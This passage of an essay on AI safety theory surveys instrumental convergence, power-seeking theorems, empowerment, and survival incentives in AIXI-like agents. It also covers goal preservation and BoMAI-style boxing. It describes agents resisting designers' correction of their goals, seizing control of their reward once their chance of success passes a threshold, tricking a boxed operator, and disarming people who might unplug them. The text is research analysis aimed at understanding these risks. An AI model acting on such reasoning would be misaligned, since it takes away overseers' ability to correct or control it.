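The problem disappears if the agent never separates Anna's wants from her mistakes. All three explanations predict tea, so an agent that uses universal imitation, as Ortega proposes, can order tea in her place without knowing why she drinks it. It needs demonstrations and a rule to continue them, but no theory of her rationality.

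But imitation loses much of what made inferring Anna's ends attractive. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often want to learn a reward because an agent has to outperform humans or work in a new environment. If Anna takes tea only because she wrongly believes that the coffee is stale, an agent that knew her reward and her mistake could bring her coffee, while an imitator would keep ordering tea.

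## What instrumental convergence implies for the choice

An imitator can order tea in Anna's place without knowing what she wants. A defender of pure induction might go further and suggest that an agent needs no goal, at least at first. If agents with almost any goal would begin by doing the same things, such as staying alive and gathering resources, then an agent without a goal could do those things too and settle on one later.

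The instrumental convergence thesis is the idea that very different goals call for similar means. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect itself, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual statement of the thesis in 2012. He wrote that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. For example, one machine's goal might be to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and another's might be to paint a company's logo on the moon. Both would fail if someone switched them off, and both could use more energy.

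The instrumental convergence thesis is only about means, so even if it is true, it gives an agent no reason to prefer one final goal to another. The two machines still have different final goals, and they might fight over a power station because each needs it for its own purpose. The idea that instrumental goals converge on a single final goal is a common mistake, and it appears in Akira Pyinya's first post on ACI.

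### Counting reward functions

Suppose an agent faces two doors. Door A leads to one outcome. Door B leads to a hall, where the agent can choose any of three other outcomes. The agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward is behind door A in 6 of them and behind door B in the other 18, so door B is the best choice in three-quarters of cases.

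Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They compare two actions, where the options after one include a copy of the options after the other. Here, each outcome in the hall is a copy of the outcome behind door A. Whenever an assignment of rewards makes door A the better choice, swapping the reward behind door A with the reward of any outcome in the hall makes door B better. Door B is therefore better at least as often as door A. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guarantee from one-half to three-quarters in examples like this one, where one action leads to a single outcome and the other to any of three.

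One version of the theorem holds however much the agent discounts later rewards, but it requires the options to match at every step along the path. Another version covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. It requires only the places where the agent could end up to match, which is much easier to satisfy. Shutdown is usually a state that the agent can never leave, so it counts as only one such place. If the agent has several alternatives, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

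Turner and colleagues also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbf{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy for reward function $R$ would get from state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step. If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the power is 1/2 at the outcome behind door A and 3/4 in the hall behind door B, since 3/4 is the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

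The action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In a small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one turn leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the turn that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

The theorem applies to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. It doesn't apply directly to AIXI, which must handle infinitely many possible environments that it observes only in part. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise and conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they have proved neither claim. They also caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorem gives every assignment of rewards equal weight, whereas designers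 try to choose good ones.

It also matters that the rewards are assigned to states. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions can depend on everything that has happened, including the agent's own actions. Suppose an agent with two possible actions is locked in a cell where nothing it does has any effect. Over ten steps it can still produce $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different histories, as many as it could outside the cell in a deterministic world. If we assigned a utility to each history independently and at random, the best history inside the cell would on average be as good as the best one outside. An agent has a reason to avoid the cell only if its utilities depend on what happens in the world and not just on its own actions. Most goals that people would give a machine meet this condition, but utility functions in general need not.

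### Useful to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's statement. The first is that survival, resources and technology would be useful to an agent that had them, and the second is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing something takes time and resources and may fail. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them try to become billionaires. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a pint of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to improve its own intelligence first.

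Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, so we treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. In any single decision between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds for the two doors if chance picks the outcome behind door B. Door B is then worth the average of three random utilities, door A is worth a single random utility, and each door is worth more half the time. So door B has an advantage only if the agent itself will choose among the three outcomes.

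When the agent has three or more acts to choose from, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, and averages are rarely extreme, so a more certain act is more often the best of the group (and also more often the worst). The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

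Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that lead to more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues' result about options. But he denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can stop and stay safe, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to nine rounds. It could plan to stop before any of the nine rounds, or never to stop, which makes ten plans. Nine of these begin with playing a round, so if the agent is equally likely to adopt any of the plans, it will probably play.

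This example depends on how we describe the outcomes. If an agent cares only whether it ends up alive or dead, and prefers to be alive, its best plan is to stop at once. The nine risky plans matter only because Gallow lets the agent care about how it got there, so that being safe after four rounds can be better or worse than being safe after none. He defends this choice by arguing that real agents can care about such things. A machine that calculates digits of π may not want to interrupt its work to seize resources. But random desires about every detail of a history are a poor model of the goals that a designer or a training process would produce.

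An argument for instrumental convergence has to explain what it means for an act to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that neither of two leading accounts supports the conclusions about danger that people draw. On one of these accounts, an act promotes a goal by making it more probable.

Gallow concludes that the thesis is partly true but mostly false, at least for agents with random desires. He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely", since an agent may be slightly more likely to choose one act than any of a million others and still almost certainly do something else. Turner and colleagues average over reward functions and Gallow averages over desires, but both assume that the agent whose choice they are predicting knows its own reward function or desires. For the defender of induction, that shared assumption matters more than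 the dispute.

### Why an agent without ends has no use for options

We can drop that assumption in the two-door example. Each of the four outcomes has a utility drawn independently from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent doesn't know these utilities when it chooses a door.

| | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns the utilities before its final choice | 1/2 | 3/4 |
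| The agent never learns them | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the agent learns the utilities in the hall, it can take the best of the three outcomes there. Otherwise the extra options don't help, because it can only pick one of the three blindly, which is no better than taking the outcome behind door A.

Turner and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a more general form. They replace the best policy for each reward function with the best policy that a limited agent knows about. In their example, the agent can end up in five states. If it acts at random whatever the reward is, it gets the average of a single draw, which is 1/2 for the utilities used here. If it knows how to reach three of the states and picks the best, it gets 3/4 on average, and if it can reach all five, it gets 5/6. Learning about the environment therefore makes an agent more powerful, which gives agents with many different goals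 a reason to want good predictions. But the agent gains this power only if it uses what it learns to serve its goal. With a policy that ignores the goal, it would get 1/2 on average however many states there were.

Now suppose the agent will learn the utilities in time with probability $q$. Door B is then worth $1/2+q/4$. If going through it reduces utility by 0.05, the agent should do so when $q$ is above 0.2. Dewey's agent, which starts out unsure of its utility function, would reason in much this way, because it already aims to do well by whichever utility function turns out to be right. An agent without any such aim has no reason to collect options in case it gets ends later, and it can't weigh the loss from door B against the benefit because it has no measure of either.

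Convergent instrumental goals can't take the place of a reward. If someone told an agent to gather resources because resources help with every goal, the agent would have no way to decide how many to gather, what to risk for them or when to start using them.

### Making options the objective

A designer could respond by making options valuable in themselves. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of such options called empowerment. It is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's next $n$ actions and what it observes after them, or roughly how much its actions can determine what it sees. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about in $n$ steps. In the hall behind door B, the agent can reach three outcomes in one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3$,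 or about 1.58 bits, compared with zero behind door A.

An agent can calculate empowerment, like expected information gain, from its own predictions, without a reward signal. An agent that maximizes empowerment would choose door B without learning what the outcomes are worth. But it would then prefer to stay in the hall if it could, because all three outcomes leave it with no further choices and so reduce its empowerment to zero.

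Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment on other grounds. The designer has to pick the number of steps $n$, and in one of their examples the result alternates depending on whether $n$ is odd or even. Empowerment also ignores how choices combine. Suppose one restaurant lets you choose soup or salad and then fish or pasta, while another gives fish to everyone who had soup and pasta to everyone who had salad. The first offers four meals and the second two, but your empowerment is 1 bit for each course in both restaurants, because you can end up with either of two dishes at each course. Turner and colleagues think the measure could be adjusted to fix this, but they prefer their own definition of power, which relies on a range of reward functions.

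The designer must also decide whose options count. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which an artificial agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became an opponent, and one that maximised it became helpful. Both agents could use the same method of prediction. Empowerment is therefore another objective that a designer can choose, and choosing it makes a goal of something that is useful for many goals.

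### Does the universal prior favour survival?

We could also get a goal from induction by finding one in the universal prior itself. Survival is the obvious candidate, because the probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture sum to less than one, and we can read the missing probability as a chance of death. An agent that plans with this mixture might then have a built-in reason to stay alive.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this reading implies. They say that an agent dies when its environment returns no further observation. The probability of death at step $t$, after history $h$ and action $a$, is the missing probability:

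$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where $\nu(e\mid h,a)$ is the probability that the agent receives input $e$ next. They prove that an agent that maximises reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state that it can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. Nobody has to write this zero into the agent.

Whether zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Suppose an agent can earn 0.6 at each of ten steps or jump off a cliff. Staying alive is worth 6 and jumping is worth 0, so it stays alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying alive worth −4 but leaves jumping at 0, so the agent jumps. With ordinary probabilities, the subtraction would make no difference, because every policy would lose the same amount.

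Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows its environment never takes an action that means certain death if rewards can't be negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, they prove that the agent takes such an action as soon as it can. The theorems don't cover AIXI, which has to estimate its chance of death, but AIXI also counts a stopped history as zero, so the choice of reward scale affects it too.

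AIXI can come to underestimate its risk of dying, because it can never observe its own death and so all of its evidence favours safety. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that its world is perfectly safe and that it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step. If it is still alive after 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis has been multiplied by $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. The probability of that hypothesis has fallen to about 11 per cent, and the agent now puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 1 per cent. If the dangerous hypothesis is true, the real chance is still 10 per cent.

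Martin and colleagues prove that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the danger on its actual path goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true danger is. It may still judge actions it never takes, such as jumping off the cliff, to be dangerous. So the prior doesn't favour survival, and an agent that trusts it may become too confident to protect itself well.

The same arithmetic applies to agents without a reward signal if they plan with the raw mixture and count a stopped history as zero. Suppose a prediction-seeking agent is predicting ten tosses of a fair coin. If it gets one point for each correct forecast, it expects 5 points from staying alive and 0 from dying. If it loses one point for each bit of log loss, it expects −10 points from staying alive and 0 from dying. It therefore prefers staying alive under the first rule and dying under the second, although both rules reward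 good forecasts.

A knowledge-seeking agent is just as sensitive to a constant added to its utility. In Ring and Orseau's version, the utility is minus the probability of the agent's history. This is never above zero, so if death counts as zero, it is at least as good as anything the agent could observe. Other theorists added 1 to the formula to fit a framework that required utilities between 0 and 1, which makes death the worst result instead. A change made for mathematical convenience therefore determines whether the agent prefers to survive. Wyeth and Hutter's framework avoids this problem, but it requires the user to choose the utility of a history that ends early.

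Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could exploit the effect. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it was competent enough, which might stop it from improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks.

### Protecting a goal from change

Omohundro also expected intelligent systems to protect their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

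Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum value of 1. Suppose it now wins 60 per cent of its games and would win only 10 per cent after the change, since it would no longer care about winning. They compare three ways the agent could judge the command.

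| Agent | Judges future games by | Expects its future self to play | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whatever utility function it will have then | As it now plans | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | As it now plans | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | As its future utility function requires | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type it by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that it would lose more games, and it still cares about that when it decides. All three can have the same beliefs about chess and how their opponents will respond, so better predictions of the outside world wouldn't make them agree.

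Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change itself in ways that keep its behaviour optimal under its original utility function. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), had concluded that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function, but his agent changed itself only when it expected a strict improvement. The later result holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. It assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, and that neither its beliefs nor its utilities depend directly on those changes. The result also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its observations. A chess-playing agent that would not rewrite its utility function might still reprogram the chessboard to report a win.

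Gallow also finds some support for this convergent goal. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will take the first prize. If the three possible results have random utilities from the same distribution, keeping its desires leads to the best result two times in three.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about what we should call irrational, but it doesn't affect the theorem. The realistic agent decides while it still has the old goal, and by definition it picks the action that best serves that goal over the whole future.

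Protecting a goal can be harmful if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it may have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also have an incentive to remove any exploration its designers added, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

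### Taking control of the reward

A reward-seeking agent has an unusually direct reason to seek power. As Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, an agent that took control of whatever supplies its reward could give itself the maximum at every step. People might then try to take back control, so the agent would have to make sure they never could. Cohen and colleagues say that hijacking the reward is "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

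Suppose people give an agent an average reward of 0.8 per step for honest work. Successfully taking control would bring 1 per step, and a failed attempt would bring 0 from then on. The agent should try once its chance of success is above 80 per cent. A more capable agent is more likely to pass this threshold, so the danger grows with ability. This informal argument assumes that the agent has such an opportunity and has learned that controlling the signal would bring more reward. AIXI may never learn this if it stops exploring too early.

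Cohen and colleagues claim to have found an exception, an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and gives it rewards. It operates in episodes, and in each one it tries to maximize only that episode's rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI therefore can't affect the outside world until the episode's rewards have been settled, so gaining power there wouldn't increase them.

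BoMAI also has to believe this. Suppose one of its hypotheses is that the reward is the number the operator types in, and another is that the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever altered that memory, both hypotheses fit all the evidence, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. But under the second, BoMAI has a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and doing something that would later change the stored number.

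Cohen and colleagues deal with this by changing the prior to penalise hypotheses for the memory they use to compute rewards within an episode. A hypothesis in which events outside the room can affect those rewards must model the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. Assuming that every sufficiently accurate dangerous hypothesis uses more memory than the true one, they prove that BoMAI will eventually plan only with harmless hypotheses, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe.

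They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some episodes so that BoMAI can learn. The more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over an episode. Both results hold only in the long run, and the safety result depends on the assumption about memory. As evidence for this assumption, Cohen and colleagues report that successful learning programs used more memory in larger test environments, but this is far from showing that the assumption holds for models of the whole world. Even if BoMAI works as intended, it has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

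BoMAI still maximises a reward signal, but if the argument succeeds, it doesn't seek power outside its room. That depends on how far ahead it looks, what it can affect in that time and which hypotheses its designers favour. This suggests that removing the reward signal may be neither necessary nor sufficient to remove the drive for power.

### Power without a reward signal

A prediction-seeking agent can take control of its observations, even though it has no reward to seize. Once it has a delusion box that shows it only zeros, it scores a point at every step for as long as the box keeps running. The box needs electricity, and someone might unplug it. Suppose there is a 0.2 per cent chance of this at every step, and the agent cares about the next 1,000 steps. If it does nothing about the risk, it can expect about 432 correct predictions. If it spends the first 100 steps permanently removing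 the risk, and predicts correctly only half the time during them, it can expect about 782.

A prediction-seeker could have as much reason as a reward-seeker to disarm anyone who might interfere. Ring and Orseau argued informally that their optimal prediction-seeker would protect its code, but nobody has proved that one that has to learn would seek resources. A prediction-seeker may be less active than a reward-seeker because it needs to avoid surprises. Without a delusion box, however, it might try to make its surroundings more predictable, and people are hard to predict. A passive predictor has none of these motives.

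Death ends a knowledge-seeking agent's learning, so it has a reason to survive while there is more to learn. Orseau and colleagues' result about avoiding traps partly supports this for the KL agent, which seeks to reduce its uncertainty about the environment. There is also a strong argument, though not a proof, that a knowledge-seeking agent would seek resources, since telescopes, laboratories and faster transport would let it make observations it otherwise couldn't. The agent might keep people alive because they are complicated and interesting to study, but it would have no objection to harmful experiments on them.

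The agent's drive to acquire resources is limited if its prior has finite entropy, because an agent that starts with finite uncertainty can expect to gain only finite information. Cohen and colleagues use this fact in their proof about BoMAI's exploration. A KL agent that starts with 100 bits of uncertainty can't expect to gain more than 100 bits in its whole life, and as it approaches that total, further resources become almost useless to it. But it might need many resources to get there, and a prior with infinite entropy sets no such limit.

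The Shannon agent seeks improbable observations, and it never runs out of them because it can watch random noise forever. This doesn't take much equipment. If each observation is one of 256 symbols, it can have at most 8 bits of entropy, and a good noise generator supplies all 8. Like the prediction-seeker with its box of zeros, the agent would then want more resources only to keep itself and the generator running.

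Unlike all of these, an imitator doesn't choose its actions for their results. Staying alive would let it continue the pattern for longer, but nothing in its rule for acting makes it prefer to survive or to have more resources. It seeks power only to the extent that power-seeking is part of the behaviour it copies.

People do seek power, though. They save money, ask for bigger budgets, lock their doors and object when someone tries to dismiss them. Suppose 5 per cent of the workers in a record argue when their manager tells them to stop a project. An imitator that has learned the pattern will argue 5 per cent of the time. It copies the instrumental behaviour without the goals it served, so it may save money that it will never need. Under its conditions, Ortega's bound limits how often the imitator departs from its demonstrators, so the imitator should reproduce their power-seeking as well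 as their restraint.

The choice of whose behaviour the agent copies is therefore crucial. An agent that copies careful clerks would be less ambitious than one that copies successful conquerors. If the demonstrations come from a machine that plans to maximise a reward, an agent that learns to imitate them well will reproduce the machine's plans, including any plan to take control of the reward, even though the agent isn't itself trying to maximise the reward. If the record doesn't show how the demonstrators would use greater abilities, as with the paperclip factory's new machine, the choice of reference machine helps determine whether the agent shows restraint.

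The way people use an imitator can also bring back an objective. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts at a task involves grabbing extra resources, and these attempts get the best results. An imitator that makes a single attempt will almost never grab them. But if a developer runs it 1,000 times and keeps the most successful attempt, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one attempt grabs resources, in which case the developer keeps one that does.
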